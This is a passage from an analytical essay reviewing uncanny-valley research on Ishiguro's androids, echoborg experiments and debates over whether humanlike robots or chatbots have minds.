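Every difference is in the direction the theory predicts. The largest are the charismatic candidate's gains of 0.93 in liking and 0.80 in insight, and the critical student's loss of 0.84 in liking. Answers varied so much that MacDorman could not show strong significance for any single question, but the combined result was significant (p = 0.03).

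He also gave participants word puzzles such as COFF\_\_, which they could complete as "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had seen the android's picture chose more death-related words, an average of 1.75 against 1.23, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.10). They also chose significantly more words such as "creepy" and "weird" (p = 0.01). The puzzles are therefore better evidence that people found the picture creepy than that it made them think of death.

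The problem is that the android in the picture had been switched off and detached from the rest of its body, so its eyes had rolled up and sunk into the head. One participant wrote that the woman "seemed to be dead", and another, interviewed later, took her for a real person who had fainted. A picture that looks like a corpse may well remind people of death, whether or not it shows a robot. To test the explanation, MacDorman would have needed a working android that people found eerie but that didn't look dead, and ideally a photograph of an unconscious person as well. He acknowledged that the results applied to only one image. He also noted that flashing the word "death" too briefly for people to notice does not seem to give them an eerie feeling, so thoughts of death can't fully explain the eeriness.

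Spee Kosloff and Jeff Greenberg, one of the psychologists who developed terror management theory, responded to the 2006 article in *Android science by all means, but let's be canny about it!* Lola Cañamero responded in *Did Garbo care about the uncanny valley?*, and MacDorman and Ishiguro replied to the commentators in *Opening Pandora's uncanny Box*. In July 2025 the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared terror management theory dead, then admitted a week later that he might have got carried away. *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Inzlicht, 2025) responds to Steven Heine, a colleague who defends the theory.

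### Ishiguro against his copy

Ishiguro also co-authored Bartneck's 2009 study, the best-known attempt to show that the valley may not exist, and served as one of its test objects. Thirty-two Japanese students each met Ishiguro, Geminoid HI-1, and HI-1 wearing a visor with LED lights that was meant to make it look less human. They sat a metre away, and the man or android asked one easy question, such as which university they attended. For half of the students, Ishiguro and the android shifted their gaze and made small movements. For the other half, both stared straight ahead, and the android moved only its lips and eyelids.

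The students rated Ishiguro as clearly more humanlike than either version of his copy (p < .001). Their ratings of the three did not differ significantly in liking (p = .544) or eeriness (p = .257). Movement did not significantly affect liking either. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that students liked the androids as much as Ishiguro himself, and that the valley should no longer hold back the development of realistic androids.

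A p-value of .544 means that if people liked all three equally, chance would produce differences at least this large in about 54% of such experiments. It doesn't show that people do like all three equally, because a sample of 32 can easily miss a moderate difference. When the team looked only at each student's first meeting, which left ten or eleven students per group, even the difference in human likeness was no longer statistically significant (p = .568), although Ishiguro is obviously more humanlike than a robot.

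The wording of the questions may also have hidden a difference. Students rated "this person" after meeting Ishiguro and "this robot" after meeting HI-1, so they may have given the android high marks for a robot and Ishiguro ordinary marks for a person, a possibility Bartneck and colleagues considered. To find a valley, researchers also need to compare the android with something less humanlike. The study had no mechanical-looking robot, and the visor, which was meant to make the android less humanlike, didn't significantly change how humanlike the students thought it was.

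The evidence for some kind of valley has grown since then. MacDorman cites a 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found a large effect across 247 results. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), people rated pictures of robots, androids and humans. They liked the androids least, rated them least friendly and felt most anxious about them. But pictures are easier to study than androids, and people who react strongly to a photograph may not react the same way when they meet the android.

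A less famous result from the 2009 study matters more for MacDorman and Ishiguro's argument. Students rated Ishiguro as less humanlike when he stared straight ahead than when he moved normally, but the same difference in behaviour didn't affect their ratings of the android. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that the students didn't expect the android to follow the human rule about looking away, just as people don't expect a cat to follow it. If so, the second step of the argument failed with one of the most humanlike machines available. In the two-second glimpses, however, small movements did affect whether people took an android for a human. Perhaps people apply the full human model only until they realise what they are looking at, which would leave experimenters very little time to use it.

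Bartneck and colleagues also complained that when people dislike a realistic robot, its developers can use the uncanny valley as an excuse to blame human psychology instead of the robot's poor social behaviour. They wanted engineers to treat bad reactions as feedback, and MacDorman agrees with them on this point.

### Meeting the android again

If eeriness wears off quickly, the valley is a smaller obstacle but a less dependable measure, because participants become less sensitive with repeated exposure. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) had students meet either Geminoid HI-2 or the mechanical-looking Robovie R2 three times within about an hour. The first meeting was small talk, and the other two were mock job interviews in which the robot was either encouraging or rude. They analysed data from 58 people.

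Across both robots, the average eeriness rating fell from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, on a five-point scale. The drop was tiny and not quite significant in a direct comparison (p = .08). It was about the same for Robovie as for the other robot, so the students may simply have been getting used to the situation. A reaction-time test of unconscious associations with eeriness found no change.

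The effects on liking were larger. Students gave Robovie 4.15 when it was encouraging and 3.26 when it was rude, but HI-2's manners made no significant difference to how much they liked it. Złotowski and colleagues take this to mean that a robot in the uncanny valley can't make people like it more by behaving well. However, to make sure that HI-2 would be uncanny, they gave this copy of a grown man a synthetic childlike voice and jerky, machine-like movements. Students rated it as only slightly more humanlike than Robovie, 2.47 against 2.17, which wasn't a significant difference. The study is therefore a poor guide to how people would get used to an android at its best, and it covered only three meetings in an hour.

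### When looks and movement disagree

The childlike voice was an attempt to create a mismatch. The leading explanation of the valley is now that a figure is eerie when some of its features seem human and others don't. *The thing that should not be*, a 2012 study by Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues, including Ishiguro, looked for signs of this in the brain using the android Repliee Q2. The researchers scanned people's brains as they watched body movements by a human, the android and a corresponding mechanical robot. The human looked and moved like a living thing, the robot did neither, and the android looked human but moved mechanically. According to The Mary Sue's *How Our Brains React to the Uncanny Valley*, the 20 participants had never worked with robots.

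The team used repetition suppression, the fall in a brain area's response when a stimulus is repeated. Responses to the android differed from those to both the human and the robot, notably in part of the parietal cortex that helps people perceive actions. Neither human looks nor mechanical movement alone can explain this, because the human shared the android's looks and the robot shared its way of moving, so the combination seems to matter. This may be because the brain predicts smooth movement from a human body and registers an error when the movement is jerky.

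That is evidence about how the brain handles a mismatch, but it doesn't by itself link mismatch to eeriness. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reported that the findings suggested mismatch was responsible for people's disgust at androids. Saygin was more careful, writing with Urgen and Kutas in *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain* (2018) that no empirical work had directly tested whether broken predictions explain the valley. That paper offered evidence from electrical brain responses that they do. The 2012 study also didn't include a machine-like body with human movement, which should produce a similar response if any mismatch is enough.

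A third explanation, besides mismatch and the fear of death, is that a face seems alive at first and then doesn't. Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots* reports that psychologists at Emory University have studied the mental processes behind the reaction. One of MacDorman's interviewees said she first saw a woman in pain, who seemed less real the longer she looked. But according to research MacDorman cites, people find humanlike robots about as eerie after seeing them for a twentieth of a second as after three seconds. This leaves little time for a face to seem alive and then stop seeming alive, although the brain may keep processing a picture after it disappears.

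The speed of the reaction also counts against any explanation that needs people to reflect on what they are seeing. By 2025 MacDorman himself favoured mismatch, and thought that beliefs about a robot's mind might strengthen the effect. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) likewise calls mismatch and broken expectations the primary psychological explanation. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* (2026) still lists the fear of death as an explanation, alongside mental conflict and the avoidance of disease. However, in a study that Złotowski and colleagues cite, monkeys looked less at realistic synthetic monkey faces than at either real or crude ones. Looking away is not the same as feeling eerie, but if the two reactions have the same cause, it is unlikely to be knowledge of one's own mortality.

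If mismatch is the right explanation, an eerie reaction is harder to interpret than MacDorman and Ishiguro's argument implies. Złotowski's team could presumably have made HI-2 less eerie by giving it either a man's voice or a child's body. The reaction shows that the voice and body don't match, but experimenters would have to vary both to find out which combinations people accept.

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, propose a mathematical model of this effect. In their model, an observer assigns a probability to each category a robot might belong to. The model calculates how surprising the robot's features would be for a member of each category and weights each surprise by the category's probability. The higher the total, the lower the observer's affinity for the robot. In simulations, affinity dropped for figures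 halfway between robot and human, and for figures whose looks and movement suggested different categories, because both kinds are surprising whichever category they are assigned to. The observer's uncertainty also changed the shape of the valley, so people with different expectations could have different valleys. The model still needs to be tested with people and a real android.

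## Whether seeming human shows anything about having a mind

Experimenters use gaze, blinking and eeriness to learn about the person looking at an android, but Ishiguro's larger claim is about what a human is. Ishiguro and Nishio open their 2007 article by asking how people would distinguish a real human from a very humanlike android. They write that someone who meets the android can't see its internal mechanism, "and thus we may simply believe that it is a human". They conclude that one can define a human either by organic mechanism or by appearance, and add that progress in artificial organs makes the distinction confusing.

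### From recognising a human to defining one

Ishiguro and Nishio make this argument in a few sentences and leave out some of the steps. In full, it might go like this:

1. People who meet an android can't see what is inside it.
2. People who meet another person can't see inside them either, so they go by how the person looks and behaves.
3. If an android looks and behaves enough like a person, people will therefore take it for one.
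4. So people recognise humans by appearance, in a broad sense that includes behaviour.
5. Whatever people use to recognise a human is also a way to define one.
6. So one can define a human by appearance as well as by organic mechanism.

Most of this reasonably describes everyday meetings. Surgery and scans can reveal what is inside people, and the team that built Geminoid HI-1 used MRI scans of Ishiguro to get the robot's shape right, but people don't scan strangers before greeting them. Experiments can test whether an android looks and behaves enough like a person, and Repliee Q2 did so only with some people and for a second or two.

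The step from recognising humans by their appearance to defining them by it needs much more support. Shopkeepers recognise banknotes by how they look and feel, but a forgery that fools them is still a forgery because it didn't come from the proper issuer. Looking human isn't necessary for being human either. A patient who lies still under bandages may look less human than Repliee Q2, but nobody concludes that he is less human. Artificial organs do pose a problem for defining humans by their organic mechanisms, since a woman with a mechanical heart is obviously still human. That is a reason to word the organic definition more carefully, but it doesn't support a definition based on appearance.

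The argument also doesn't show that a humanlike android has a mind. That would require the further premise that anything with a human appearance has one, which Ishiguro and Nishio don't assert. When they describe the Geminoid, they call the robot the "body" and the operator the "mind".

Ishiguro has since become more sceptical about definitions. In his interview for Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026), he said that "we do not have a definition of a human" and that the Turing test is therefore meaningless. He also objected that the original test uses only text, which makes it easy to cheat, whereas people also interact through gestures and eye contact.

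If the objection is that text is too narrow, a richer test such as the Total Turing Test would help, but if it is the lack of a definition, the richer test is meaningless too. Turing's test doesn't need a definition, though, because the interrogator compares the machine with an actual person whom everyone agrees is human. Ishiguro's alternative is to build a robot and "see if you can feel the humanity there", which also relies on people's judgement.

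Ishiguro attributes the disagreement to culture. Europeans, he told Nautilus, believe in human divinity and think they can define humanity, while the Japanese can feel humanity in natural things, for example at a shrine. He suggests that 2,000 years on a small island made the Japanese feel like members of one family. He offered no data for these generalisations. His interviewer, who grew up in Greece, replied that Greeks had also lived with the sea, earthquakes and volcanoes, and Ishiguro agreed that they had many gods, as Japan originally did. Even if he is right about the cultures, feeling humanity at a shrine doesn't show that the shrine has a mind.

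### Four combinations of body and words

Experimenters can test whether people judge by the body or by the words, because the two can come from different places. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, arranged the possibilities in a grid much like this one:

| | A person chooses the words | A computer program chooses the words |
|---|---|---|
| Human body | Ordinary person | Echoborg |
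| Android body | Geminoid | Andrea |

An ordinary person's body and words both suggest a mind, and people almost never wonder whether one is present unless something seems odd. The four-year-old in the personal-presence study decided that Ishiguro was a robot after Ishiguro had limited his movements to match HI-1's, so a person with a mind can also fail to seem human.

A Geminoid speaks a person's words because AI could not hold a conversation when Ishiguro's team built it. Ishiguro and Nishio report that most visitors to HI-1 first thought somebody was waiting, then looked more closely, realised it was a robot and became nervous. Once they were talking, they concentrated on the conversation and the strange feeling vanished. Ishiguro's impression was that within five minutes they accepted the robot as him. These are the builders' recollections and come without numbers. If they are accurate,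 the visitors credited the mind to the man who was speaking, just as people on the telephone credit it to the caller and not to the telephone. Ishiguro and Nishio themselves wonder whether people treated HI-1 as a communication device of this kind.

An echoborg is the reverse, a person who speaks a chatbot's words. The person wears a hidden earpiece and repeats aloud whatever comes through it, a technique called speech shadowing. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. Corti and Gillespie replaced Milgram with a chatbot in three experiments with ten-minute conversations. Each experiment compared an echoborg with a chatbot whose replies appeared as text on a screen.

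- In the first, 41 interrogators typed messages to a person and to the chatbot Cleverbot, and had to say which was the person. Those in the echoborg group knew that the two women facing them were only repeating other people's or programs' words.
- In the second, 58 people had to decide whether their partner was giving them a chatbot's words or was a person pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot.
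- In the third, 41 people believed they were meeting another participant, and nobody mentioned chatbots. The words came from Cleverbot, Mitsuku or Rose.

| Experiment | Result | Text on a screen | Human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Picked out the real person | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| First | Human likeness of the chatbot (1–10) | 2.14 | 4.05 |
| First | Human likeness of the person (1–10) | 8.76 | 8.15 |
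| Second | Thought a person was imitating a chatbot | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Third | Said they had talked to a computer or robot | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |
| Third | Human likeness of the partner (1–10) | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| Third | Comfort during the conversation (1–10) | 5.52 | 3.44 |

When interrogators could compare a chatbot with a person and knew what to look for, they judged by the words. A human body made the chatbot seem more humanlike, but not enough to pass as a person. When the words would have been odd either way, the body swayed the decision. When people had no reason to think of machines, the body largely determined their judgment. Of the 20 people who spoke with a woman who talked nonsense, 15 suspected that she was acting or following a script. Some guessed that the study was about how people talk to someone shy, or to someone with a disability such as autism.

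In the third experiment, nearly everyone who met the echoborg thought a human being was talking to them, yet they rated her 2.70 out of 10 for human likeness, no better than the chatbot on the screen. People evidently use that scale to describe how someone comes across, so an android's rating, whether high or low, doesn't show whether people believe it is human.

The people who met the echoborg were mistaken about who had composed the woman's sentences, but they were right that she had a mind. So the experiments show how readily people assume that speakers compose their own words, but they don't show people finding a mind where none exists.

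The samples were small, and only one woman played the echoborg in each of the last two experiments. A researcher typed what participants said into the chatbot, sometimes paraphrasing, so the program never had to process speech. Replies took about five seconds on average. Participants also knew they were in a laboratory, which may have made them quicker to suspect an actor.

In the remaining combination, both the body and the words are artificial. For *Conversations with Andrea*, Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) put an android named Andrea in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days in autumn 2023. Andrea sat behind a stone table, and visitors pressed a button to talk to it. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the replies. It is a chatbot based on a language model, a program that learns to write from a vast amount of text.

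Of the 44 visitors the team interviewed, nine had at first mistaken Andrea for a real person. Curiosity was the most common reason for talking to it, and five of the 14 who hadn't talked to it said it felt uncanny. Visitors rated its usefulness in a museum at about 7 out of 10, whichever wig and voice it had. Many wanted it to present the exhibits, nine suggested the ticket counter, and two thought a microphone and loudspeaker would be enough without the robot. Their main complaints were that it spoke only English and was slow, with a typical delay of 5.4 seconds.

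Of the 4,436 requests in the logs, the largest group, 1,608, were personal questions. Visitors asked Andrea its name, how old it was, how it was doing and what its favourite food was. They may have been getting to know somebody, but they could equally have been testing the software or playing along. They also cut Andrea off 640 times in the four days for which the team has a count. In about 300 replies, ChatGPT said, contrary to its instructions, that it was an AI language model, which probably made Andrea seem less human. The interviewers never asked whether Andrea had a mind, so the study shows that visitors would talk to an android as if to a person, but not what they thought it was.

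In these cases, whether people go by the body or the words depends largely on what they already believe about the situation. When they see a human body, they assume the words have a human author unless they have a reason to doubt it. Recognising that the body is an android gives them that reason, and they then look for whoever or whatever is producing the words.

This makes it hard to infer a mind from people's reactions. The same chatbots spoke on the screen and through the woman, so if they had minds in one condition, they had them in the other. Yet most people recognised them as machines on the screen, and hardly anybody did when the woman spoke their words. People have only looks and behaviour to go on with each other, and that works well enough because human bodies almost always come with human minds. An android's makers deliberately reproduce these outward signs without the human mind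 that usually produces them, so the signs are much weaker evidence of a mind in an android.

The chatbots of 2015 were far weaker than current language models. They matched phrases, lost track of the conversation and rarely detected their own misunderstandings. In the first experiment, a human body raised the rating of the chatbot's words but not of the person's, so Corti and Gillespie concluded that the body matters less as conversation improves. A current model might score close to a person with or without a human body, and people in the third experiment might not need to explain its replies as acting or shyness. Their reactions would then be even weaker evidence of where the words came from. The model's abilities might still be evidence about whether it has a mind, but researchers would have to study the model itself, which they can do without an android.

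### Robots as depictions

People greet robots, thank them and feel sorry for them, even though they know that robots run on batteries. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that this behaviour is not contradictory if people treat a social robot as a depiction, like a puppet or a statue.

Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think about the marble, the statue, or the young man preparing to fight Goliath. Someone looking at a robot can likewise think about the machinery, the figure it forms, or the character that the figure represents. People interact with the character while remaining aware of the machinery and the figure, and they can switch their attention between them in an instant. At one Danish event, a serving robot offered a woman water and said "Cheers!" She raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, then talked about the robot to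 her friends in Danish as if it weren't there.

A study that Ishiguro co-authored fits Clark and Fischer's account well. Ninety children aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with the mechanical-looking robot Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. Those two answers are strange together if Robovie is simply a someone or simply a thing, but on their account, the character has the feelings and the owner sells the machine. On whether Robovie was alive, 38% wouldn't commit either way.

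If they are right, a strong reaction to an android is no more evidence of a mind than tears at a film are evidence that somebody has died. The tears are real, but the viewer is crying about a character. Ishiguro, too, sometimes talks about androids as portrayals. His group is building one of the novelist Natsume Sōseki, who was violent at home, and the researchers argued about whether the android should be violent too. Ishiguro proposed leaving out Sōseki's bad side, because a statue shows the positive aspect of a person.

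Several commentators whose replies appeared with the article disagreed. Eng, Chi and Gray compare robots to the actors in a haunted house. Visitors know that the werewolf is an actor, but this makes little difference when it chases them down a dark corridor. In experiments they cite, some people who had to switch off a pleading robotic cat apologised to it and tried to reason with it. People also went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line, as they do with human groups, and acted spitefully towards robot supervisors that criticised them, more so when the robots were humanlike. Eng, Chi and Gray argue that people don't take revenge on depictions. In their view, people see robots as real social agents with a different sort of mind, moderately able to think and act but less able to feel.

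Others objected on different grounds. Orgs and Cross argued that a robot that hands someone a drink takes part in a genuine social interaction, whatever it looks like. Malle and Zhao accepted that most current robots are depictions but expected future robots to do what today's only portray. Ziemke and Thellman (2023), in *How puzzling is the social artifact puzzle?*, found the supposed contradiction less puzzling than Clark and Fischer did and preferred a simpler account, in which people just attribute mental states to robots.

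Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, answered that none of this counts against their view. They argue that depictions produce real emotions and real results, and that calling them "mere" depictions overlooks how much audiences care about King Lear. Clark reports shouting "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. They also suspect that people who say a gadget has a mind of its own are speaking metaphorically, and would say no if asked whether it literally had one.

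Clark and Fischer's argument is weaker when they claim that if people see a robot *as* a real agent, it can't be one. Seeing someone as a police officer doesn't mean they aren't one. Clark and Fischer also define a genuine social agent as a living being, which excludes every robot regardless of the evidence. And their doubts about whether computers would ever converse properly now look mistaken.

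The robotic cat example doesn't show which side is right, because people also plead with characters in make-believe. A situation with real consequences would be a better test. Clark and Fischer imagine a forklift running into a man and then into a robot, and expect a bystander to call an ambulance only for the man. That seems right, though it is a thought experiment. But their account is limited in a way that matters for Ishiguro, because people can treat something as a depiction only if they know it is one. Those who glimpsed an android for two seconds and took it for a woman weren't pretending, and neither were the people who met the echoborg.

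Both sides are describing how people treat robots. Two other commentators, Stibel and Barrett, distinguish the question of when people perceive something as an agent, which belongs to psychology and anthropology, from the question of what makes it one, which belongs largely to philosophy.

### A body that grew

Another criticism is about the android itself. Ziemke's *Are Robots Embodied?* distinguishes several versions of the claim that thinking requires a body. Some researchers mean any physical body. Others mean a body shaped like a living thing's, with similar senses and movements, which would include humanoid robots. The strictest view requires a living body.

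The strict view goes back partly to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who compared a watch with a newt. A watchmaker makes the springs and wheels first and then assembles them, while a newt starts as one cell and grows its parts from the inside outwards. The watch follows its maker's plan and can't repair itself, whereas the newt carries its own plan and the material to repair damage. An android is clearly like the watch in these respects, because its makers assemble it from parts and it can't renew its skin when the silicone wears out.

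Lindblom and Ziemke wrote about the moving body and the social mind in *Body-in-Motion* (2005), and about cognitive development in infants and androids in *The social body in motion* (2006). Someone who takes the strict view could object that an android has a humanlike shell but lacks the living, developing body on which human social cognition depends. A baby learns what a reach or a glance means by reaching and glancing among other people for months, while its body keeps changing. An android has an adult's face from its first day and does not go through this development. When it shifts its gaze at the right moment, it may be reproducing behavior that people learn in childhood without any of the understanding they gain along with it.

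This is a strong objection to treating an android as a model of the human mind, but it doesn't by itself show that no machine could have a mind. Human minds develop in living bodies, and it would take a further argument to show that they couldn't come about in another way. Ziemke also describes a wheeled robot that copied just one detail of a cricket's body, the distance between its ears, and so needed less internal processing to pick out certain sounds. The right shape can sometimes help in this way even when the body isn't alive and didn't grow.

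### The smaller claim

Ishiguro's best reply to these critics is that he doesn't need androids to have minds. Ishiguro and Nishio describe the scientific task as answering "how humans recognize human existence/presence". A researcher can study which faces, movements and pauses make people respond as they would to a person without taking a view on what the android experiences, just as someone can study optical illusions without believing in them. If that is the task, it doesn't matter that androids had no childhood, and experimenters can test Clark and Fischer's account by varying what people know about an android. Ishiguro can then limit his argument to how people recognise humans and drop the claim about defining them.

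The programme then no longer explains what a human is, which was the ambition Ishiguro announced with Asada in 2006. He could try to recover some of it by arguing that being human is partly a matter of how others treat you. He told Nautilus that when he gets drunk and forgets the evening, other people remember it for him, so his memory is "in society". He also said that a self is a collection of the personalities one has with family, students and colleagues. If other people's recognition helps to make someone a person, then studying recognition is studying part of what a person is. This would need much more argument, because it seems to imply that people whom others refuse to recognise are less human. It would also be a claim about social standing, and an android could have plenty of that without having a mind.
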